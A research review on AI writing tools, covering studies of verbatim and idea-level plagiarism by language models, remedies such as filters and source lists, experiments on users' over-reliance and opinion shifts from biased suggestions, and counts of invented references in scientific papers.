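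On average, between 7% and 15% of the text in the answers matched something online, depending on the model. Informative writing had at least three times as much overlap as creative writing, and encyclopedia articles had the most, at over 27%. The researchers found similar rates in two collections of real conversations with chatbots.

These percentages overstate plagiarism, because a 50-character match can be a stock phrase. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, wrote "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". But two comparisons suggest that memorisation explains part of the overlap. Models copied almost twice as much when writing news articles about events before their training ended as when writing about later events. They also copied more than people did in stories and explanations. At least half of the human texts had no match.

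Film reviews were an exception, because some of the human reviewers had plagiarised. Of 135 human-written reviews that consisted almost entirely of existing text, 101 contained passages copied from older reviews on the same website.

Long matches were much rarer. About 2.5% of answers contained a matching run of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. At that rate, one writer might never see a 1,000-character match, but a tool that generates a million drafts would produce about 100. Code was especially common among the longest matches, even though no prompt asked for it directly.

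Some of the matches were real quotations, which the models did not reliably credit to the right speaker. A text-matching tool could help in these cases because the wording is correct, so a match would lead the writer to a page that might name the speaker.

There is less recent evidence, but it is somewhat reassuring. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), models wrote research papers from the titles and abstracts of published ones. The GPT models did not reproduce the rest of the originals, even for 2019 papers that were probably in their training text. *Mimir* (2026) describes a small model whose developers compared its output with their own training data, using ordinary prompts and prompts meant to provoke copying. They found that the model did not systematically reproduce long, distinctive passages. Outsiders can't run this check on most commercial models,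 because the companies keep their training data private.

### Copying ideas without the words

Tests for matching words miss a lot of plagiarism. Suppose a newspaper reports: "Schools that moved the first bell from 7:30 to 8:30 saw attendance rise, but only where bus timetables changed too. Families without cars gained nothing from a later start if the bus still came at 6:45." A student asks a chatbot about school start times and gets this answer: "Delaying the opening of the school day by an hour reduces absence, though only in districts that also reschedule transport. A pupil who depends on a bus that still arrives before seven gets no benefit."

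The two versions don't share two consecutive words, so a text-matching checker finds nothing. But the chatbot's version presents the reporter's finding, the condition attached to it and the example that explains it in the same order. If the student hands it in without a source, she takes credit for the reporter's work. Adding a citation would solve the problem, with no change to the wording. The paraphrase could be plagiarism without infringing copyright, which generally protects the expression of facts and not the facts themselves.

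Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, looked for this kind of copying in AI-written research. They asked 13 experts in language processing to search for the sources of 50 documents. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 36 of them as new proposals on topics the experts knew well. The other 14 were examples that earlier researchers had published to show what AI could do.

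The experts scored each document from 1 (completely novel) to 5 (a method that matched one or two earlier papers point by point). A score of 4 meant that much of the method combined two or three earlier works. For each 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the earlier papers' authors and adjusted the score if those authors disagreed with it. After these checks, 12 documents (24%) had a confirmed score of 4 or 5. Counting the cases in which the authors could not be reached would raise the total to 18 (36%).

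In one proposal, the AI had taken a "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how strongly items are connected, from an earlier paper and renamed it a "resonance graph". Every other part of the proposed method also had a counterpart in that paper. Reviewers in a previous study had rated the proposal's novelty without noticing the source.

The experts in Gupta and Pruthi's study knew they were looking for plagiarism, so they may have been too quick to find it. In four cases, the original authors lowered a score by two points or more. The results show that a reader who judges only whether a proposal seems new can easily miss copying. They don't show that AI copies ideas more often than people do, because nobody searched human-written proposals in the same way.

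This weakens a more optimistic result from Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar (2026), in *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines*. Six experts rated proposals from systems that work through a problem in several steps. Two systems averaged 4.17 out of 5 for novelty, while a simpler method of drafting and self-criticism averaged 2.17. The experts did not search for copied sources, though more elaborate systems may well copy less.

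*LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) argues that such copying results from how models generate text, whatever the user intends, and calls it "automated plagiarism". The renamed matrix fits that description. But the essay applies evidence about copied words to ideas, and a similarity between two methods doesn't prove that a model took one from the other, since people also arrive at the same idea independently. The writer needs to cite the earlier work in either case, which is hard if the tool doesn't indicate that the work exists.

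### What the remedies catch

Model developers can reduce copying by removing repeated passages from the training text. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* cites an experiment in which models trained without this step produced ten times as many memorised tokens. Removing duplicates often improves a model's performance as well, according to *FictionalQA* (2025).

Filtering text out of a model's training data does not prevent every exact match. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives examples of models completing passages word for word after researchers had removed matching text. Some of these completions are harmless, such as a list of US presidents with their dates, which a model could piece together from many sources.

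Developers can also train a finished model to avoid copying. In *ParaPO* (2025), this training reduced the overlap in runs of 11 words from 16.8% to 12.3% in one model's creative writing, and from 8.7% to 7.5% in another's. Overlap in runs of five words barely changed, but this matters little because many of these are ordinary phrases.

A product developer can instruct the model not to reproduce existing text. When Aerni and colleagues tried this, the average overlap fell from about 16% to 6% for Llama models and by at least three percentage points for GPT and Claude. But models still occasionally copied passages of 600 to 700 characters, so the instruction was least effective in the most serious cases.

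Output filters suit those cases better. A filter compares a draft with a collection of existing texts and blocks long matches before the user sees them. Aerni and colleagues saw signs of such filters in 2024, when Gemini sometimes returned an error and OpenAI's models sometimes stopped mid-sentence, though long matches still got through. The developer has to choose how long a match must be before the filter blocks it. If the minimum is too short, the filter will block common phrases and legitimate quotations, and if it is too long, the filter will miss whole copied sentences. Changing a few words in a copied passage can also keep the filter from detecting it.

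A tool could show the writer where matching text appears instead of blocking it. This would detect the same passages as a filter but let the writer decide whether to quote, cite or rewrite them. It would also be more useful for quotations and for editing, where the matching words may be the user's own published work. But the page the tool finds may itself be a copy, so a writer who cites it without checking could credit the wrong person.

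Reworded text is harder for plagiarism checkers inside writing tools to catch, because they first have to find the source. Gupta and Pruthi tested this step with 480 research proposals, generated by GPT-4o as deliberate plagiarism of known papers. When GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given both the proposal and its source, the models detected about 89% of cases. When the models had to find the source through an academic search engine, GPT-4o caught 68.5% and Claude 51.3%. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 proposals it was given. All the proposals were plagiarised, so the results don't show how often these methods would wrongly flag original work.

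Built-in checks can also give false reassurance. The system that wrote the 36 new proposals compared its ideas with published papers and discarded those that were too similar, but this step removed only about 1%. The proposals the experts identified as direct copies had all passed such a check.

Software that compares meanings can find passages that word-matching misses. In *More of the same?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) used such software to compare more than 26,000 scientific papers with earlier work, excluding any pair of passages that shared five consecutive words. The share of text that closely resembled recent papers averaged 0.43% from 2015 to 2020 and reached 1.34% in 2025. Only 5.3% of the matching pairs of papers had a detectable citation between them.

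AI may have contributed to the increase, but the increase began in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and the researchers did not establish a cause. They also warn that similarity alone does not imply misconduct, because scientists in the same field often describe the same things in similar ways. A writing tool could use this method to suggest earlier work for the writer to read and perhaps cite, but it should not label a match as plagiarism.

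A simpler option for tools that search the literature before they write is to list the papers they retrieved beside the draft. The list would miss anything the model drew from its training data, but it would give the writer a place to start looking for an idea's source, and the tool would not have to infer that source afterwards.

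## Experiments with writers: over-reliance and designs meant to reduce it

A list of retrieved papers beside a draft helps only if the writer opens them. Developers therefore need to know how people behave when a tool offers them text, and which designs change that behaviour. Researchers can find this out experimentally by giving similar groups of people different tools and comparing what they write.

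Over-reliance is harder to detect in an essay than in a quiz, where each question has a right answer. Researchers use several measures for writing, each of which captures a different part of the problem.

### How researchers measure over-reliance

The most direct way to measure over-reliance is to plant errors in a tool's suggestions and count how many people accept. Researchers also have to count the correct suggestions that people reject. Suppose an editing tool offers a writer 40 good changes and 10 bad ones, and she accepts 36 of the good ones and 8 of the bad. The developer then adds a warning, and she accepts 20 good changes and 4 bad ones. She now accepts half as many errors but also rejects 16 more good changes. Bad changes still make up about 17% of those she accepts, compared with 18% before, so the warning has made her accept fewer changes without making her much better at telling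 good ones from bad.

Planted errors work better for testing reliance on facts and references than on arguments, because an argument can be weak without being wrong. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) point out that much of the research on over-reliance has used decisions with right and wrong answers and overlooked open-ended tasks.

Textual overlap is the similarity between the tool's suggestion and the finished text. It is easy to calculate and does not depend on self-reports. But a writer may keep a sentence because it is good, so Welzel and Vincent call overlap "adoption" and use "overreliance" only when adoption does harm, such as in an assessment of a student's own reasoning or a text that misstates its author's views. Overlap also falls when a writer rewords a suggestion, even if the idea and any errors in it remain.

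Researchers can also ask people for their opinions after they write, and compare the answers with those of people who had no help or with the same people's earlier answers. This can detect influence that doesn't appear in the text. It can show that the tool changed an opinion, but not that the new opinion is worse.

In recall tests, people try to quote or explain what they have just written. Those who can't may have paid little attention to it, but a person can understand an argument well without being able to repeat a sentence from it.

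Questionnaires measure the sense of ownership, for example by asking whether people feel like the author of the text. If the tool wrote a third of the text, a low score may be accurate. The feeling also doesn't reliably predict what people tell readers. *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Draxler and colleagues in which people felt less ownership as the AI contributed more, but still identified themselves as the authors.

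### What a suggestion leaves in the text

Welzel and Vincent asked 47 people to read "After Twenty Years", a short story by O. Henry in which a policeman finds that the old friend he has come to meet is a wanted man. Each person did two writing tasks, one with an AI suggestion and one without. In the analysis task, they judged whether the friend, Bob, had been wise to keep the appointment, and the suggestion was a complete answer. In the creative task, they rewrote the ending from the policeman's point of view, and the suggestion was a five-point outline with a note on what to focus on. The researchers varied the task order and which task came with AI. They had recruited 54 people online but excluded seven for using outside tools.

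People who write about the same story will share many words anyway, so the researchers also compared the suggestion with the unassisted responses, whose writers had not seen it. If the assisted responses were closer to the suggestion, the suggestion was probably the reason.

They used four measures of similarity. The simplest divides the number of distinct words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either. The measure of structure compares words along with their parts of speech. For meaning, a language model converts each text into a list of numbers, and software calculates how close the two lists are. The measure of tone compares whether sentences are positive, negative or neutral.

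| Similarity to the suggestion | Both tasks, without AI → with AI | Analysis task (complete answer) | Creative task (outline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0.093 → 0.108* | 0.104 → 0.128* | 0.082 → 0.087 |
| Structure | 0.025 → 0.042* | 0.035 → 0.061* | 0.015 → 0.021 |
| Meaning | 0.642 → 0.676 | 0.670 → 0.707 | 0.615 → 0.643 |
| Tone | 0.040 → 0.092* | 0.070 → 0.147* | 0.011 → 0.036* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference, one that chance alone would produce at most about one time in 20. The researchers compared many scores without choosing a main one in advance, and the overall result for shared words only just reached that threshold. They treat all the results as exploratory.

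The changes are small in absolute terms. If the suggestion and the response each contained 100 distinct words, they would share two or three more words overall, and about four more in the analysis task. But the increase in the analysis task equals 0.9 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's scores vary), which is large compared with the usual differences between writers.

Overlap probably misses part of the influence. After the assisted task, 37 of the 47 people said they had used the suggestion. Of these, 22 said it had given them direction, while only 10 mentioned wording. In total, 28 people thought they would have answered differently without it. The measure of meaning should detect borrowed ideas, but it did not rise significantly, perhaps because everyone was writing about the same few events.

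The complete answer had more effect than the outline. Welzel and Vincent conclude that changing the form of help may reduce unwanted adoption more than adding warnings would. However, the complete answer was always paired with the analysis task and the outline with the creative one, so the tasks could also explain the difference. An outline also contains fewer phrases to copy. Neither form clearly saved time: people took about three minutes longer with the complete answer and nearly five minutes longer with the outline, though chance could explain both differences.

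### Personalised suggestions

Some developers try to make AI text sound like the user, as Google does with its "Match writing style" command. Two experiments from 2026 suggest that personalised help leads people to use more AI text, but their results differ on how it affects users' sense of ownership.

Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, had 176 people write a business email without AI, a project proposal with AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", an AI writing coach. The tool offered one sentence at a time, and only when the writer asked. Even so, AI text made up about 30% of the assisted drafts. On a scale from 1 to 7, the writers' sense of ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter than for the email. They also reported about 0.9 points less effort on the assisted drafts. Raters found the quality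 broadly similar, although the proposals scored 0.28 points lower.

For a randomly chosen half of the participants, the tool matched its suggestions to a sample of their earlier writing. This raised ownership by 0.43 points, less than half of what the writers had lost. It also raised the share of AI text by about five percentage points. The random assignment makes this comparison more reliable than those between tasks, since people may feel more attached to a cover letter than to a proposal.

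Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Personalization Paradox*, personalised the content of suggestions instead of their style. They asked 46 people to read two newspaper articles on opposite sides of a debate and then write an argumentative essay of 350 to 500 words. Everyone could highlight passages while reading and ask for AI suggestions while writing. The tool drew only on the passages the writer had highlighted for one group, and on both full articles for the other.

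Highlighting became a way to supply the AI with material, although the researchers had expected it to give writers a sense of control. People in the personalised group highlighted 45% of the text, compared with 5% in the other group. They accepted more suggestions (49% against 31%) and made about a third as many edits. Unchanged AI text made up 92% of their essays, against 71%. They rated their ownership of the writing lower (3.7 out of 7, against 4.8) and felt less in control of it. They were about as satisfied as the other group, so a developer who only asked customers whether they liked the feature would probably have missed the problem.

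Both results can be right. A sentence in the writer's own style may feel like something they would have written, whereas an essay assembled from their highlights leaves them little to write. The amount of AI text also differed greatly between the experiments. But personalisation increased the use of AI text in both, so a higher ownership score is not evidence that people rely on a tool less.

### Suggestions that change opinions

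A tool can influence what people think as well as what they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had configured to argue for one side. The assistant influenced both the opinions in the posts, as assessed by 500 independent judges, and the writers' answers to a later survey. Most participants did not notice the bias, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023).

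Several of the same researchers have since run two more experiments, with 2,582 participants in total. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports that people's views again moved towards the assistant's. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both experiments in detail.

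In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. As some of them typed, GPT-3.5 suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept with the tab key. Others had no help, or only read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. On a five-point scale, those who wrote with the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those who had no help. Reading the list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone do not explain the whole shift.

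About 30% of the people who saw suggestions accepted none of them, and their opinions shifted too. This result is less certain than the main one, because these people chose to reject the suggestions and may have differed from the rest in other ways. If it holds, a developer cannot measure a tool's influence by counting accepted suggestions.

The second experiment had a stronger design. The researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before having them write about the death penalty, votes for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Some wrote with suggestions from GPT-4, which leaned left or right depending on the topic. Their opinions moved towards the suggested positions, while those of people who wrote without the AI did not change.

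Few participants realised this. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

The experiments were not designed to explain why the shift happens. People may change their opinion to match what they have written, or infer their opinion from it. The suggestions may also make some arguments easier to think of. *Reactive Writers* (2026) proposes another explanation, in which the writer notices a suggestion and then develops it with their own experiences and reasoning. A suggested idea could then influence the text even if little of the AI's wording remained, but the study does not establish cause and effect.

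The researchers made these assistants biased on purpose, so a half-point shift doesn't show how biased an ordinary tool is. It still gives developers a reason to test which side their tools' suggestions favor on disputed subjects, because users are unlikely to notice and report a bias.

### Recall, brain activity and learning

The best-known experiment on recall comes from the MIT Media Lab. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) divided 54 people into three groups, who wrote essays with a language model, a search engine or no tools. The participants were aged 18 to 39 and came from the Boston area (Chow, 2025). Each person kept the same method for three sessions. Eighteen of them returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used the model wrote without it and those who had used no tools wrote with it.

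The researchers recorded brain activity through electrodes on the scalp, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). They reported that connections between brain regions were strongest in people who wrote without tools and weakest in those who used the model. Users of the model also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting them. In the fourth session, those who had stopped using the model still showed reduced connectivity in some frequency bands. The researchers warned of "potential cognitive costs" and wrote that, over four months, users of the model had "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels".

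These claims go well beyond the evidence. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reports that scientists warned against reading too much into such a small experiment. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, welcome the research and its data but criticise the analysis. They calculate that a study of this design needs about 159 participants for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The fourth session had 18, and some comparisons of essays by topic used two to four essays per group.

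The statistics on brain activity are hard to interpret. A connection was "significant" in this study if it was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer significant connections did not necessarily have weaker brain activity overall. Stanković and colleagues also found that, in one frequency band, the group using the model had more such connections than the group without tools, which does not fit the simple pattern the original paper describes. Even a real drop in connectivity could reflect lower motivation or a change of strategy.

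The recall results are also unclear. The original paper contradicts itself on whether people who had stopped using the model quoted their essays more accurately than those who had just started using it. Stanković and colleagues add that quoting one sentence is a weak test of understanding. People who used a search engine quoted as well as those without tools, which does not fit the claim that handing more work to a tool steadily weakens memory. The participants also said they were short of time, which may have led them to rely on the model more than usual.

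The remaining result is believable but narrow. People who have a model help them write an essay under time pressure remember the essay's wording less well soon afterwards. One would expect this if they did not write all of it, and it does not prove lasting harm.

An experiment by the economist Germán Reyes had more hopeful results. Students with access to AI wrote essays of about the same quality as before, but a week later, without AI, they wrote essays with better style and more relevant content. The improvement was larger among students who had asked AI to explain concepts. Those who had it generate text wrote better essays while they had access, but the advantage disappeared when they lost access. Students with AI also spent less time drafting and more time reading and searching for information. Those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn, so it is uncertain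 how much students would benefit if a tool steered all of them towards that kind of use.

### Warnings and expressions of uncertainty

The easiest measure to add is a standing warning, such as the line under ChatGPT's text box that tells users it can make mistakes. In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift in participants' opinions. Science News reports that a disclaimer similar to ChatGPT's did not help either.

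Warnings take almost no time to read, but these results suggest that they do little to counter biased suggestions. They might work better for invented references, because people can look up a reference but have no equally simple way to check an argument for bias. The experiments did not test this or measure whether the warnings discouraged people from using good suggestions. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that warnings may need to appear at the same time as the biased text. A writing tool could do this for references by flagging any that it cannot find in a database.

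A model's answers can also include expressions of doubt. Welzel and Vincent cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which people were less likely to over-rely on wrong answers that contained phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...". The effect depended on the wording. Welzel and Vincent do not give the size of the effect or say whether people also rejected correct answers more often.

An expression of doubt helps only if it appears more often beside wrong answers than beside right ones. If a model hedges everything, its hedges, like a standing warning, don't help users tell which answers to check. If it hedges some answers but sounds sure of an invented reference, users may trust that reference more than if the model never hedged. Developers therefore need to test the wording the same way as abstention, by counting separately the right and wrong answers it discourages users from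 trusting.

### Source links and steps that make the writer think

Visible sources have more promising results. In another experiment that Welzel and Vincent cite, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared explanations with clickable sources. Explanations increased people's trust in both correct and incorrect answers, while sources made people more likely to rely on correct answers and less likely to accept incorrect ones. Welzel and Vincent report only the direction of the effect, not its size.

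The benefit probably depends on how easy the advice is to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues, whose research Welzel and Vincent also summarise, found that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's advice against the effort of doing the task themselves, and rely on the advice less blindly when checking is easy. A link to the relevant paragraph should therefore work better than a link to a 30-page paper. This matters most when the cited article is real but does not support the claim, because a working link can reassure a writer who does not read the article.

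Developers can also add steps that make people think before they see or accept an answer, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several, including one that made users choose whether to view the AI's suggestion. Welzel and Vincent report that these steps reduced over-reliance but often made the system less usable and less satisfying. The experiment used decisions with right and wrong answers, so the effect on essays is uncertain.

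In a note-taking experiment by Chen and colleagues, also cited by Welzel and Vincent, users preferred the most automated assistance because it took less effort, even though it engaged them less. A developer that adds extra steps may therefore lose customers to one that does not.

The kind of extra work writers do also matters. Zhang and colleagues describe research by Joshi and Vogel in which people who had to write longer prompts, and so had to work out what they wanted to say, felt more ownership of the resulting text. In Qin and colleagues' experiment, the personalised group put its extra effort into selecting material for the AI. That group spent about nine and a half minutes reading, compared with six and a half in the other group, and still accepted more AI text.

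Science News reports that Naaman's own solution is to write down some thoughts before turning to AI. A tool could require users to write a few sentences before it offers any text. The idea fits the evidence on opinions, but it comes from a personal habit and has not been tested as a design.

### Comments in place of rewritten text

An editing tool can point out a problem instead of rewriting the passage. Lou and colleagues built AnchoredAI, a tool for Microsoft Word that attaches comments to particular words and sentences, as a human editor would. They compared it with a chat panel in Word. Twenty-two university students used both tools to revise standard essays from a US college admissions test. They had eight minutes per essay and worked either on grammar and style or on structure and argument.

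The chat panel's answers averaged about 300 words, and students often pasted in whole passages. The other tool produced about 14 short comments per essay. When students worked on grammar and style, they pasted an average of 199 words at a time with chat and 35 with comments, an effect size of 1.55 (researchers usually call 0.8 large). They changed 22.5% of the essay with chat and 6.8% with comments. One student said of the chat version, "I kind of just copy-pasted the whole revised essay."

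The difference was smaller when students worked on structure. They pasted 186 words at a time with chat and 69 with comments (an effect size of 0.98), and changed similar shares of the essay with both tools. This makes sense, since reorganising an argument requires large changes whichever tool suggests them.

With comments, the students also felt more in control and more like the main contributors to the revision. They took about the same time with both tools, partly because the researchers had set a limit. But working with comments was much harder, with average mental demand rising from 52 to 81 on a 100-point scale and effort from 41 to 73. Frustration did not change significantly. Lou and colleagues regard the extra effort as a "desirable difficulty", a challenge that leads people to process information more deeply. Several students agreed, but people with a lot of routine writing to finish,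 such as office workers answering emails, might not.

Students who pasted fewer words may not have accepted fewer errors. The researchers did not plant bad advice, so the experiment cannot show whether comments made students better at rejecting it or just made them ignore more advice, good and bad. The students were also revising other people's essays, to which they had no prior attachment. Still, comments divide a revision into separate decisions, and an error is easier to spot in a 29-word comment than in a rewritten page.

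Writor, the prototype by Liu and colleagues, applies the same idea more strictly by giving feedback without text to copy. Experts reviewed it but did not measure its effect on students. Developers have better evidence that comments reduce wholesale copying than that they improve learning.

### Records of which words came from AI

A writing tool could also track which words the AI produced, so that the writer knows what to check or disclose. Zhang and colleagues tested a simple version of this, an editor that showed each AI sentence in grey until the writer accepted it, then turned it black like the rest of the draft. They recommend the grey text because it makes acceptance a deliberate choice. Writers' sense of ownership still fell, but every participant with AI help saw the grey text, so the experiment can't show whether it made any difference.

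The marking also disappeared just when a record would become useful. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future tools could show the percentage of a draft that came from AI, mark those passages permanently and separate human edits from accepted suggestions in the revision history. Their editor already logged accepted suggestions, so they could estimate that AI had written about 30% of the drafts. A developer with a similar log could build such a display without changing the model.

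Welzel and Vincent tested a web-based editor in which writers paste any AI text they have consulted, and bars in a side panel show how similar the draft is to that text. The bars change as the person writes, but the editor doesn't block anything. Four university students tried it on a three-paragraph text while thinking aloud. One saw a bar jump after pasting in AI text and found this helpful. Another tried to bring the bars down. A third decided from the panel that there was room to use more of the AI's suggestion, the opposite of what a developer might intend.

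The study had four participants and no comparison group, so it shows only that some writers notice such a display and respond to it. The student who tried to lower the bars illustrates a risk, because a borrowed idea still needs a citation after rewording has lowered its score. Welzel and Vincent warn against using such tools to define good writing as writing with low similarity, or to enforce rules.

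The general approach has some outside support: Liu and colleagues cite earlier research as evidence that tracking the origin of text can restore writers' sense of control. But a sense of control doesn't ensure accuracy. A record of AI text could help writers find the passages that need checking, though nobody in these experiments measured whether writers then checked them. It also wouldn't help with ideas that writers took from a suggestion and put into their own words.

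### Short sessions, small groups and older models

Most of these experiments lasted less than two hours, and participants risked little by accepting a poor sentence. Writers who could fail a course or mislead a client may check more carefully, but they may also face tighter deadlines. The experiments on opinions had more than a thousand participants each. Those on comments, highlights and similarity displays had between 4 and 46, so their effect sizes are much less certain.

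The models are also out of date. Williams-Ceci and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o, as did Lou and colleagues, and Qin and colleagues used GPT-4.1. Current models write better and make fewer mistakes, but their users may become less watchful and miss a larger share of the mistakes that remain. To find out whether the loss of attention outweighs the drop in mistakes, a developer could plant a few false references in otherwise accurate drafts from a current model and count how many the writers catch.

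The evidence is thinnest on long-term use. Kosmyna and colleagues' experiment ran for four months, but each person wrote only three or four essays. Reyes followed students for a week after they had used AI, and the experiments on opinions measured only the immediate effect. People who use a writing tool every day might learn where it goes wrong or gradually stop checking its output. Product developers can study this better than most academics because, with users' consent, they can track how often the same people edit or reject suggestions over many months.

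## Surveys of users and counts of errors in published papers and court filings

Surveys and counts of errors cover theses, journal articles, court filings and other writing that mattered to the people who did it, which most of the experiments on over-reliance do not. A count can include mistakes that the writer and everyone who checked the text missed, which a survey cannot record because users can report only what they noticed.

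### What users say worries them

For *Generative AI Use in Professional Graduate Thesis Writing* (2026), Saito, Tajika and colleagues surveyed all 230 MBA students at Waseda University in Japan who were due to graduate in March 2026. They sent the survey after examiners had assessed the theses, and 83 students replied. Of those, 79 had used AI, including 64 who had used it "quite a lot".

The students chose their concerns from a list. Of the 79 who had used AI, 75.9% were concerned about the accuracy of its output and 38.0% about citations or sources. Some were unsure about the university's rules (31.6%) or felt that they were not thinking fully for themselves (21.5%). Only 12.7% had no particular concern.

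An invented reference is also an inaccuracy, so some students worried about citations may have ticked only the broader answer. The gap between the first two figures therefore doesn't prove that students worry less about citations than about other facts. The list also had no option for plagiarism or crediting the wrong person, so the survey doesn't measure how common those worries are.

Despite their concerns, the students rated the improvement in their theses highly, at an average of 6.27 on a seven-point scale. Although 78.5% had used AI to draft or rewrite text, only 34.2% described it as a tool that wrote for them. Most preferred to call it an editor or a brainstorming partner.

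In follow-up interviews with eight volunteers, some said they asked the AI to find faults in their arguments, or probed further when it strongly agreed with them. Some also consulted a second model. These are sensible ways to test an argument, but they don't replace looking up a reference.

The survey covers one programme that did not prohibit AI, and keen users may have been more likely to reply. Two of the researchers also develop one of the tools the students rated. People elsewhere also use AI despite their doubts about it. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites one survey in which many law students worried about relying on AI, and another in which 96% of summer associates (students working at law firms) used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

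A more basic limit of self-reports is that a student who handed in an invented reference without checking it doesn't know it is invented, and so can't report it. People may also be reluctant to admit carelessness, so Xu and colleagues' survey may understate how many researchers paste in references unchecked. Researchers can avoid both problems by looking for errors in the finished documents.

### Invented references in 2.5 million papers

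The largest such count, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers come from four archives. Three hold preprints, which are papers that authors post before peer review, and the fourth, PubMed Central, holds published biomedical articles.

The researchers used software to extract the title of each reference and search for it in an index built from two large scholarly databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1% of the references. Many of the rest were not academic works or had badly extracted titles. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, removed the non-academic entries, which left 2.33% unmatched, and extracting the titles again reduced this to 1.54%. The researchers then searched Google Scholar for the rest. They accepted a reference if they found a clearly matching record,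 or if several papers cited a work with the same title.

Some references that failed every step were genuine, such as articles in journals that the databases don't cover. The share of unmatched references had stayed fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, so Zhao and colleagues treat the earlier share as their method's normal error rate and count only the increase above it.

Suppose an archive receives 100,000 references a month. Before 2023, 1,000 of them went unmatched each month, and now 1,400 do. If ordinary causes still explain 1,000, the other 400 are probably inventions. But the method can't show which 400 these are. An unmatched reference picked at random has only a 29% chance of being invented (400 out of 1,400), which is far too low to justify accusing its author. The estimated total of invented references can still be good, because it depends only on the difference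 between the two periods.

The method assumes that the ordinary causes of unmatched references stayed the same. If authors had begun to cite more genuine works that the databases lack, it would wrongly count those as invented. Zhao and colleagues varied their assumptions and got similar results. They also found more unmatched references in fields and papers whose wording showed more signs of AI use. This is what one would expect if AI caused the increase, although a correlation can't prove that it did.

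| Archive | Main subjects | References checked | Estimated share invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedicine | 19.2 million (from a 10% sample of papers) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

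PubMed Central has one of the lower rates but is so large that it accounts for nearly two-thirds of the monthly total. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references in the four archives for all of 2025. The data end in August, so the figure assumes that the trends continued for another four months and is much less exact than it looks.

The researchers consider their estimate a lower bound. Like Xu and colleagues' checker, their method checks only titles, so it misses many corrupted references. It can also accept an invented work that several papers cite, and Google Scholar contains a growing number of entries that exist only because other papers cite them. The estimate also excludes unsupported citations, which Zhao and colleagues believe are more common than invented ones.

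The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release and well after people had started using chatbots to polish their prose. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it came from AI search and research assistants, which supply citations automatically. If so, developers increased the risk by adding source-finding features that were meant to make citations more reliable.

### How many papers contain an invented reference

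A rate of 0.39% sounds negligible, but a paper has many references. If each reference in a paper has the same chance of being invented, and each error is independent of the others, the chance that a paper with 30 references contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0039)³⁰ ≈ 0.11

or about 11%. At SSRN's rate of 1.91%, it would be about 44%.

In practice, the errors cluster in some papers, because one author pastes in a chatbot's whole list of ten sources while another never uses AI for references. The same number of errors therefore affects fewer papers. At arXiv's rate, 1,000 papers with 30 references each would contain about 117 invented references. These would appear in about 111 papers if the errors were independent, but in only 39 if each affected paper had three.

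The results for arXiv, where papers average about 30 references, suggest that unmatched references are somewhat clustered in particular papers. The share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, well short of the 11 expected without clustering. The comparison is rough because some of these papers would have had an unmatched reference anyway.

Zhao and colleagues stress that the problem extends beyond a few very bad papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with at least half of their references unmatched rose by only 0.1 percentage points. On SSRN it rose by 2 points, which fits their description less well. If those SSRN papers had reference lists of ordinary length, they would account for at least 1 point of the site's 1.91% rate, or more than half. Developers can't assume that the worst users cause nearly all the harm, but in some fields they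 may cause a lot of it.

Inexperienced authors were more likely to cite works that don't exist. On arXiv, last-named authors on papers with invented references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than authors on similar papers without them. Authors working alone or in small teams also had higher rates of invented references. Newcomers know less of the literature and are less likely to notice that a title looks wrong, so a tool for students needs stronger checks than one for experienced researchers.

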